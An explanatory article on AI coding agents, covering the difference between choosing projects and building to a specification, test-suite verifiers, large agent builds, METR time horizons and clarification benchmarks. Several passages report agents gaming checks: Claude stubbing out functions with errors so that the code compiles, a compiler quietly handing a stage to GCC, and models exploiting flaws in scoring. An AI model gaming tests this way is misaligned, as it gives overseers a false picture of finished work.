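# AI systems that choose what software to build and AI systems that build to a specification

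## Being given a task, a goal or a free choice of project

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads files, writes code, runs it, checks the result and tries again, until it finishes or somebody stops it. Such systems quickly became routine. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase by May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its agent Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025.

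What an agent does depends heavily on what people give it at the start. Often this is a specification, a statement of what a program must do. It can be a written description, a set of tests, or an existing program whose behaviour the new one has to match. A specification usually comes with a verifier, which is anything that automatically checks a result against it. The most common verifier is a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the software and compare the output with the right answer. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering for language models, works this way. The model gets a real codebase and a real bug report, and its change counts as a success if it fixes the bug and the project's own tests pass. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from the low single digits to the top of the scale in two years.

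A spec-following system is told what to build and decides only how to build it. A project-choosing system also decides what to build, for whom, and whether to build anything. The same language model could do either job, depending on which decisions people keep for themselves. People still mostly decide what to build. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

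### Three levels of choice

Anthropic explains the range of choice through the way its employees' work changes with experience. A newcomer gets a request such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it." Somebody more experienced gets a goal and designs the approach: "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load." The most senior people decide which problems deserve work in the first place, and their question is "What should the team build next quarter?" The same ladder serves for machines. (Anthropic has since graded its own research work on a finer scale of automation levels, AL0 to AL5.)

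Suppose a public library has a small program for booking its meeting rooms, and every Monday the staff export the week's bookings to a spreadsheet. One week the columns are scrambled because someone has booked a room for "Knitting, beginners" and the comma in the title has pushed everything after it one column to the right. A librarian asks a coding agent to repair the export. The agent can reproduce the failure, and it can easily test a fix by creating the same booking, exporting the list, reading the file back and comparing every field with the original. The agent has finished when the fields match, and it can get there without considering what the library is for.

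Suppose the manager complains instead that two groups keep turning up for the same room, and asks the agent to make this happen less often. The agent now has a goal but no method. The program may check that a room is free and save the booking a moment later, so two residents can both book it if they press the button in the same second. Staff may be writing telephone bookings in a paper diary. The largest room might have a folding partition, with the program treating the whole room and its left half as unrelated spaces. A database rule would prevent the same-second clashes but not those caused by the diary. The agent also has to work out conditions the manager never mentioned, since a program that refused every booking would also eliminate clashes. This task is underspecified, meaning that its description leaves out information the agent needs to do what the requester wants.

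Agents already handle some work of this kind. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer who knew what needed attention but not the cause gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days. Anthropic also reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended class of coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model judged success.

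When the agent has a free choice of project, the library gives it access to its software and some money, and asks what the library needs, if anything. The agent has no failing test or complaint to start from. It might send residents text reminders so that fewer of them miss their bookings. It might rebuild the booking page so that blind residents can use it with a screen reader, add a waiting list, or connect the library's booking system to the town hall's. It might recommend that the library scrap its program and buy one. The money might do more good if the library spent it on opening on Sundays, in which case the agent should build nothing.

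### The contrast stated formally

Repairing the export is a search with a definite end. Write $s$ for the specification and $V$ for the verifier, which takes a program $p$ and returns 1 if $p$ meets $s$ and 0 if it does not. A spec-following system has to

$$\text{find } p \text{ such that } V(p, s) = 1.$$

The search may be enormous, and the system may fail at it. But $V$ returns an answer every time the system runs it, often within seconds, so the system can make progress by writing, running and correcting code without human involvement.

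A project-choosing system has to pick a project $g$ from the set $G$ of everything it might do:

$$\text{choose } g \in G \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}[B(g)] - C(g).$$

Here $B(g)$ is the project's benefit to someone, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability), and $C(g)$ is the cost in money, computing, staff time and later upkeep. $G$ also includes doing nothing, which has zero benefit and zero cost, so a project is worth building only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost and no other use of the effort does better.

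On paper this looks like ordinary optimisation. The difficulty is that nobody can hand the system $G$ or $B$. The set of possible projects is open-ended; a librarian could double the list above over lunch. The benefit function is worse. Suppose that text reminders would free 300 room-hours a year which absent bookers now waste, that an accessible booking page would let a dozen blind residents book without telephoning, and that each costs £2,000. To rank the two, the library has to add up benefits to different people,

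$$B(g) = \sum_i w_i \, b_i(g),$$

where $b_i(g)$ is the benefit to person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that the library gives to that person's benefit. Counting rooms and residents more carefully may improve the estimates of $b_i$, but it will not produce the weights. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, made the general argument about public policy: in a society whose members hold different values there is no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, and policy problems have no definitive description. They called such problems "wicked".

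In 1935 Herbert Simon, then a student and later a founder of artificial intelligence, studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. The rule in economics was to divide the money so that the next dollar would bring the same return from either use. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) recalled seeing no evidence that anyone followed this rule. He did not see how anyone could, because no function put better leadership and better-kept grounds on a common scale. Instead, the officials responsible for supervision wanted more money for leaders, those responsible for the grounds wanted more for maintenance, and each group pursued the partial goal that its own department could act on.

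A library can do the same by picking a stand-in for benefit, such as room-hours used per week, and telling the agent to raise it. This makes the problem much more tractable, but it also turns a free choice into a goal, because whoever picked the measure has made the largest part of the choice. Without a stand-in, evidence about $B$ is slow to arrive and incomplete. The library learns how the reminders affected attendance only after months of use, and it never learns what the waiting list would have done, because it did not build one. To choose well under these conditions, a system needs project judgement, the skill of telling in advance which projects or next steps are worth the effort. Researchers often call this taste.

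An AI system that is free to choose its projects still works within limits that people set. A library, for example, would give its agent a mandate, which is a standing purpose with a budget and permissions. The agent would look after the library's software, stay within a monthly budget, and leave residents' records alone unless a librarian agrees. Because people supply the purpose, a system can choose projects before anyone has settled whether it needs goals of its own.

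| Level | People supply | The system supplies | Check in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A specification and a verifier | A program | The exported file matches the bookings |
| Goal | An aim, perhaps with a rough measure | A specification, then a program | Fewer clashes, with no fewer bookings |
| Free choice | A mandate | A project (or none), a specification, a program | Nobody has written one |

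### Deciding what to build, before coding agents

Long before language models, software engineers had noticed that writing code was the smaller part of their difficulty. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the work into essence, which is designing a program's interlocking concepts, and accident, which is expressing those concepts in a programming language on a particular machine. If accidental work takes up a share $a$ of all effort, removing it entirely speeds up the whole by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. The gain is twofold if $a$ is one half, and a tenfold gain requires $a$ to be nine tenths. Brooks doubted that the share was nearly that high. He thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build, because clients usually do not know what they want and cannot specify it fully until they have tried some versions.

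Brooks wrote that even perfect verification can establish only that a program meets its specification, and that much of the work of building a program is debugging the specification. In the notation above, $V(p, s) = 1$ does not show that $s$ was worth satisfying. He also thought that the most radical way to construct software was to buy it instead.

Coding agents now generate ordinary software from a statement of the problem whenever the statement comes with a good test. Brooks was wrong about this "automatic programming", which he found hard to imagine spreading beyond a few tidy cases such as sorting. His point about deciding what to build still holds, but he mostly meant the detailed requirements of a product that a client had already asked for, which is the double-bookings level of the ladder. Only his advice to buy software instead of building it addresses whether a project should exist.

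Simon (1973) had by then asked, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, whether problems without clear tests are beyond computers in principle. He listed conditions that make a problem well structured. The first is a verifier, meaning a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a process that a machine could use to apply it. The others are that the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between, that it knows the available moves, that it has an accurate picture of how the outside world responds, and that all this takes a practicable amount of computation. An architect designing a house meets almost none of these conditions. The client mentions a family size and a budget, and the architect supplies the other requirements while working, as each one calls up the next. Considering the heating system, for example, leads the architect to think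 of a target indoor temperature, and then of the coldest night to expect and the heat that the walls will lose. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured part of a problem that is ill structured as a whole.

Simon concluded from this that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that solving the ill-structured kind requires no new mechanism, only a large memory of relevant knowledge and a way to retrieve the right part of it. He argued that the world presents people with ill-structured problems, which become well structured as they are prepared for a solver. In a benchmark like SWE-bench, this preparation happens before the model starts, when someone notices the bug, judges it worth reporting and writes tests. Simon's architect does much of the preparation without help, which is a strong reason to expect machines to manage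 goals as well as tasks. But the architect still starts with a goal, because a client has asked for a house.

In 1964 the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels studied how people find a problem before they solve it. They gave 31 art students an hour each to draw a still life from any of 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, about half the students chose quickly and spent the hour developing their first idea. The rest kept picking things up, rearranging them and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels described the quick starters as solving a problem and the others as finding one. Art critics judged the problem-finders' drawings more original. Five years after graduation, the problem-finders had more successful careers,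 and eight of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding had left art.

The study is small, and Sawyer, who admires it, was once Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student. Later work found a much weaker effect. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity*, pooled 40 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in creativity. Abdulla also notes that two teams using similar methods in the 1970s reached opposite results on whether work spent on formulating a problem is associated with better solutions. The experiment is more useful for the distinction it draws than for predicting careers, and that distinction is a matter of degree, because the researchers chose the 27 objects, the hour and the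 still life.

Csikszentmihalyi used the distinction to criticise Simon, who with his colleagues had written programs that rediscovered scientific laws from data. One program, BACON, arrived at Kepler's third law of planetary motion. As Liu (1996) summarises the objection, the programmers had given BACON its problem, rules of thumb and data, whereas in the problems that interested Getzels nobody knows the problem, the method or the solution beforehand. To match Newton, a program would have to recognise that there was a question about gravitation. Simon and his co-workers had conceded early on that their programs relied on people for significant problems. They replied that a program working backwards from a theorem does pose new problems for itself, but those problems are steps towards a theorem that someone supplied.

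By 1987 Simon had a better answer. He argued that scientists search among possible problems much as they search among possible theories, and that surprise often sets off the search. Milwaukee surprised him because his training in economics had led him to expect something else, and he worked for fifty-two years on the problem he found there, how people reason when they cannot optimise. KEKADA, a program he had written with Deepak Kulkarni, already worked on this principle. When a result differed from what it predicted, it looked for an explanation. A coding agent might do the same on noticing that the library's largest room is booked every Thursday but stands empty. This is a plausible account of where problems come from, but it explains less well which of them deserve the effort. On that point, Simon says only that the Milwaukee topic mattered to his professor's research.

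### Long work on a goal that someone else chose

A coding agent's ability to work for a long time unattended, often called autonomy, is different from freedom to choose what to work on. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, at a success rate of 50%: about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Somebody else set all these tasks, so even a horizon of several weeks would only measure how much assigned work a system can complete.

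Anthropic's test of each new model shows how much a system can achieve when it has no say over the goal. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The possible speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

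Agents had much more freedom in a research project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Several Claude-powered agents worked in parallel on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. Their score was the fraction of the performance gap they recovered, $(x - f)/(c - f)$, where $x$ is the result, $f$ is the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and $c$ is the performance of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000, although the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the question and written the scoring rubric, so the agents were working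 toward a given goal, as in the library example of reducing double bookings.

Choosing a project can take almost no time by comparison. A language model asked what the library should build may propose text reminders within seconds. It has then chosen a project, which the safety agents did not do in 800 hours. Neither the speed of the answer nor a long time horizon is evidence that the reminders are worth £2,000.

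## Building to a complete specification

Suppose the library decides the reminders are worth the money and writes down exactly what they must do. The program sends one text message 24 hours before each booking. It sends nothing for a cancelled booking, and if someone moves a booking, the reminder moves with it. The staff also write 20 tests that create bookings, advance a simulated clock and check the outgoing messages. This specification is complete in the sense that running the tests is enough to determine whether the program is finished, so the agent never has to ask anyone what the library wants.

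### The agent's loop

The agent begins by reading the code, because a language model has no information about the library's program until the code is in its context window, the limited stretch of text that it can process at once. It lists the files, searches them for the word "booking" and opens the ones that look relevant. Then it plans, usually by writing a short list of steps, such as adding a table of pending reminders and a job that checks the table every few minutes. It edits a file or two, runs the tests and compares the results with the specification. Perhaps 17 of the 20 tests pass, and the three failures all involve bookings that someone has moved. The agent rereads that part of the code, finds that the program updates the booking but not its reminder, fixes this and runs the tests again, stopping when all 20 pass.

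The comparison with the specification is what makes long runs possible, because without it mistakes accumulate. Suppose that a job takes $n$ steps and that the agent gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others. With no checks, it gets the whole job right with probability $q^n$. For $q = 0.99$ and $n = 500$ that is 0.7%. Now add a verifier that runs after every step and sends the agent back whenever it detects an error, but misses a share $m$ of errors. The probability of getting the whole job right becomes

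$$\left(\frac{q}{q + m(1-q)}\right)^{n}.$$

A verifier that misses one error in ten raises the 0.7% to about 60%, and one that misses one in a hundred raises it to about 95%. Halving the agent's error rate without adding a verifier would raise the 0.7% only to about 8%. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and an agent that has misunderstood something may fail the same way at every attempt. But they explain why people who run agents for days at a time put so much work into tests.

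### A compiler and a port

Two large builds from 2026 show where such a verifier comes from. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Both men work at Anthropic and used its models, so these are a developer's accounts of its own product. However, the compiler's code is public, and people outside the company have used the Bun port.

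| | C compiler | Port of Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 at peak |
| Duration | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost of running the models | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Output | 100,000 lines | A change adding about a million lines |
| What counted as right | Compiler test suites, an existing compiler, existing programs to compile | The old source code and Bun's test suite |

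Carlini ran his agents with a short script that started Claude with a fixed prompt and restarted it as soon as it finished, for nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session began with no memory of the last, so he had the agents keep notes on their progress and on approaches that had failed. He limited the test output to a few lines because thousands of lines would have filled the context window. He also added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running them all.

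Carlini asked for a compiler that used no outside code, was compatible with the established compiler GCC, and could compile Linux. He fixed some of the architecture but left the implementation to the agents. No agent was in charge of the rest. Each one usually picked the next most obvious problem from those the failing tests revealed, claimed it by writing a small file with the problem's name, and fixed it. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

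While hundreds of separate tests were failing, 16 agents could each work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler only the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agent could hand more files back to GCC until it found the ones causing the failure. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. This made GCC part of the specification, because a file was correctly compiled if it could replace GCC's version in a working kernel.

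The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary of the review, Lattner thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

Sumner had a more detailed specification from the start, because the program, Bun, already existed. It was 535,496 lines of Zig, and mistakes in managing memory caused crashes and leaks. Zig programmers have to write clean-up code wherever it is needed, whereas Rust does much of the clean-up automatically and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner wanted a Rust version that behaved the same way. Bun's test suite could check this because it was written in TypeScript, so it worked whichever language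 Bun itself used. On one platform, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they caught code that the compiler had accepted but that would have freed the same memory twice.

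None of the first draft worked. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a task list. Once the program compiled, they worked from the failing tests instead. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually the whole suite passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted.

Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Once, when he asked for everything to compile, Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty stubs, which did compile. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

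Sumner also decided to do the port. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have improved anything else, and he says that Bun would never have done this. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time. The agents reduced the cost $C(g)$ in the formula for choosing a project so much that the port became worth doing, although its benefit was much the same as before. Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the port since June 2026. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained the version number of a Bun release that had not yet come out.

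### Scores in place of a pass mark

Sometimes a verifier returns a number instead of a pass or a fail. Anthropic's test with AI training code has this form:

$$\max_{p} \; \frac{T(p_0)}{T(p)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(p, s) = 1,$$

where $p_0$ is the code that Claude receives, $T$ is the time a program takes to run, and $V$ stands for the correctness checks. The agent can tell after every run whether its last change helped, but no result marks the end of the job. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup Claude had reached by April 2026 is not a real-world training speedup.

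A test by METR shows how much the starting code can matter. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 recorded improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models started from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain.

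The small gains do not contradict the 52-fold result, because the two tests used different models and starting code. Although both had a fixed goal and an automatic score, the speedrun was far harder because people had already used up the easier ideas. Automatic scoring makes bad ideas easy to reject, but the agent still has to think of a good one. Two of the speedrun's most active contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that did not work.

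The agents in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors thought of their own hypotheses and experiments. They had a score for every idea, so an agent could try an unpromising method and learn within one experiment whether it worked. Computing cost about $22 per hour of agent work. But the score measured success in the experimental setting, which is not quite the same as finding a method that a company could use.

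A published paper can also supply the specification. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a paper and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale 15 months later.

### How time horizons work

METR's time horizons come from tasks with complete specifications. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed; for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. Each model then attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its usual form, the curve is

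$$P(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time that a person needs, $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when $t = h$. The horizon for an 80% success rate is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of only three.

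On many tasks near its horizon, a model succeeds or fails consistently rather than about half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee could do in two hours, because an employee who already knows the code would often be quicker.

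*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at roughly four months. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026), but that set also soon became too easy to measure the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any measurement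 above 16 hours was unreliable. Anthropic quotes METR's estimate for that model as "at least" 16 hours.

Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can hide large changes in how fast models are improving.

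*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new round of measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A model that designs a test has no verifier to run its design against, so it must skip the comparison step of the loop.

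Critics of the time horizon object mainly to the neatness of its tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended tasks and value judgements, none of the tasks involves other agents, and few require the solver to use a limited resource sparingly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This gap makes METR's measurements a poor guide to how a model would perform on a less carefully specified job, but it does not make them wrong, because the two sets of figures describe different kinds of work.

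### What passing the tests leaves out

METR reached a similar conclusion about its own scoring when it found that agents perform substantially worse if it judges their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. The same difference appears on SWE-bench, where maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, reviewed changes that had passed the tests and rejected about half for poor code quality or breaking the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 80% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable change for only about 40% of the bugs. The lower figure reflects how much maintainers want from a change besides a fixed bug. It doesn't measure how far models are behind people, because maintainers reject human contributions too.

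This kind of quality is hard to test. In the library's case, an agent could pass all 20 tests by copying the booking code into a second file and editing the copy. The reminders would work, but the next person to change the booking code would have to change both copies, and might not know the second existed. Carlini saw so much such duplication that he gave one agent the sole job of merging repeated code. He considers the compiler's final code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. It also became fragile, and new features and fixes frequently broke something else.

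Tests also miss behaviour that nobody thought to check. The port of Bun had passed its whole suite when Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one place the old program set aside storage in blocks of 2,048 entries, but the port used 64, a temporary value that no agent had replaced. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. Another fault appeared only in the released version, because Rust removes certain checks from released code and one of them contained a step that the program needed. Bun 1.4.0 also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, so the port has probably removed more faults than it added.

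An agent can also satisfy a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. Carlini's compiler could not produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its code came to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The compiler calls GCC for that stage instead, which Carlini describes as cheating. Linux still starts, so a test that checked only for this would pass. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler also produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. A test suite that checks only whether programs give the right answers would not detect this.

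Developers can turn some of these omissions into new tests. Sumner's team now continuously feeds machine-generated input to Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files), and 100 billion runs have led to about 15 fixes. Faults that are harder to specify still require a person or another model to read the code. Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. Many of its staff, though not all, think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can review it.

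## Filling the gaps in an incomplete specification

The staff who wrote 20 tests for the library's reminders had already decided every detail of how the reminders should work. Most requests give much less detail. The manager might write "Please text people before their booking", without saying how long before, or whether a knitting group that meets every Thursday should get a message each week or one for the whole term. The agent can fill some gaps by reading the code, which shows whether the library stores telephone numbers and what happens when somebody moves a booking. The code doesn't show how many messages the group will tolerate, so the agent has to ask the manager or assume an answer.

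### Noticing, asking and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) distinguishes three abilities: noticing that information is missing, asking a question that obtains it, and using the answer. It uses the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had judged complete enough to work from. GPT-4o summarized each report, keeping the general problem but leaving out the details an agent would need to solve it. Coding agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user. It had the full report and a list of the files to change, and it replied that it did not have the information if a question went beyond these.

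To test whether models notice missing details, the researchers randomly gave each model either a full report or a summary, with a prompt that allowed questions. The mildest prompt invited questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest warned that success depended on having every relevant detail. A model was right if it asked questions about a summary or asked none about a full report, so guessing would score about 50%. In a separate test, every model had to ask questions, and the last column gives the average number of questions asked.

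| Model | Right, mild prompt | Right, moderate prompt | Right, strong prompt | Questions when required to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 3.5 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.0 |

Without an explicit prompt, the models almost never asked questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked none under any of the three prompts, although it is about as good at fixing bugs as Claude Sonnet 4. Llama asked unnecessary questions about more than nine in ten of the full reports under the two stronger prompts. The study covered only the first three turns, so a model that noticed a gap later was counted as having missed it.

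When they had to ask, most of the models asked reasonable questions. Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 obtained about the same amount of information, but Qwen needed 50% more questions. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Deepseek and Qwen asked immediately, often about things that were in the code.

With the user's answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, Deepseek 59% and Llama 54%. The models also differed in how well they used the answers. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained nearly identical amounts of information, but Sonnet 3.5 fixed 39.6% of the bugs and Haiku 3.5 fixed 26.8%. Qwen often searched the code for a faulty file even after the user had given its location.

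GPT-4o's summaries are vaguer than most real bug reports, which usually include an error message or some code even when they omit something important. The source, SWE-bench Verified, is also a problem, because a model that remembers a fix has little reason to ask about the bug. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* because leading models have memorised many of its problems.

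Trinh and her colleagues at Scale AI tested newer models on 300 other tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators hid three to five necessary facts in each task, and the agent could discover most of the gaps only after starting work. With all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the software tasks and 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide when to ask for the hidden facts, these figures fell to 9% and 39%. The three other models scored between 1% and 5% on the software tasks.

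The collapse looks less dramatic given the number of gaps in each task. Claude found 61% of the missing facts in the database tasks, and tasks in the benchmark had 3.8 missing facts on average. If Claude found each fact independently, it would find all of them in about $0.61^{3.8} \approx 15\%$ of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 39% of the time. The close match with the measured result is partly luck, because neither gaps nor attempts are really independent. But the calculation shows how a model that notices most gaps can still fail most tasks.

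The most recent models do fairly well when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then had to build the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67% of the jobs. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% without questions, 49% with them, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start, so questions closed about 62% of the gap for Luna. Misunderstanding explains some of the remaining gap. When the researchers later tested the nine models on requirements that the client had fully explained, the models got 3% to 6% of them wrong. The instructions told every agent to clarify the important details, so the results provide little evidence about whether Astra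 would notice a gap without prompting.

### Fewer and better questions

A manager who has to answer 50 questions about text messages might as well write the program herself. The benchmark *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, March 2026) therefore measures how efficiently agents ask questions. It includes three ambiguous versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One omits the goal, so the agent knows the background but not what to produce. Another omits a premise, such as the order in which to sort a list. The third replaces a precise term with a vague one, such as "clean up". GPT-4o solved 89% of a set of clear problems but only 9% of the ambiguous versions, and it did worst with vague terms.

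One of the benchmark's measures, Average Turns to Clarify, is the average turn of the conversation in which an agent resolved a missing premise. It counts only the premises that the agent did resolve, so an agent can score well by clearing up one easy point and ignoring the rest. Efficiency-Adjusted Recall corrects for this. If a task has $n$ missing premises and the agent resolves premise $i$ in turn $t_i$, the score is

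$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \,\text{resolved}} \frac{1}{\log_2(t_i + 1)}.$$

A missing premise counts 1 if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third, and 0 if it never does. GPT-5-Coder scored highest of the 11 agents, at about 0.72. It recovered 95% of the missing premises, in 1.5 turns on average. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% but took 1.9 turns, and scored about 0.61. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, took 1.6 turns but recovered only 40%, and scored 0.29.

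GPT-5-Coder led partly because it put several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and only then ask about the sort order. Bundling questions interrupts the user less often, but the formula penalises only the number of turns. An agent that sends 12 questions at once therefore gets the same penalty as one that sends a single question, even though the user has more to read.

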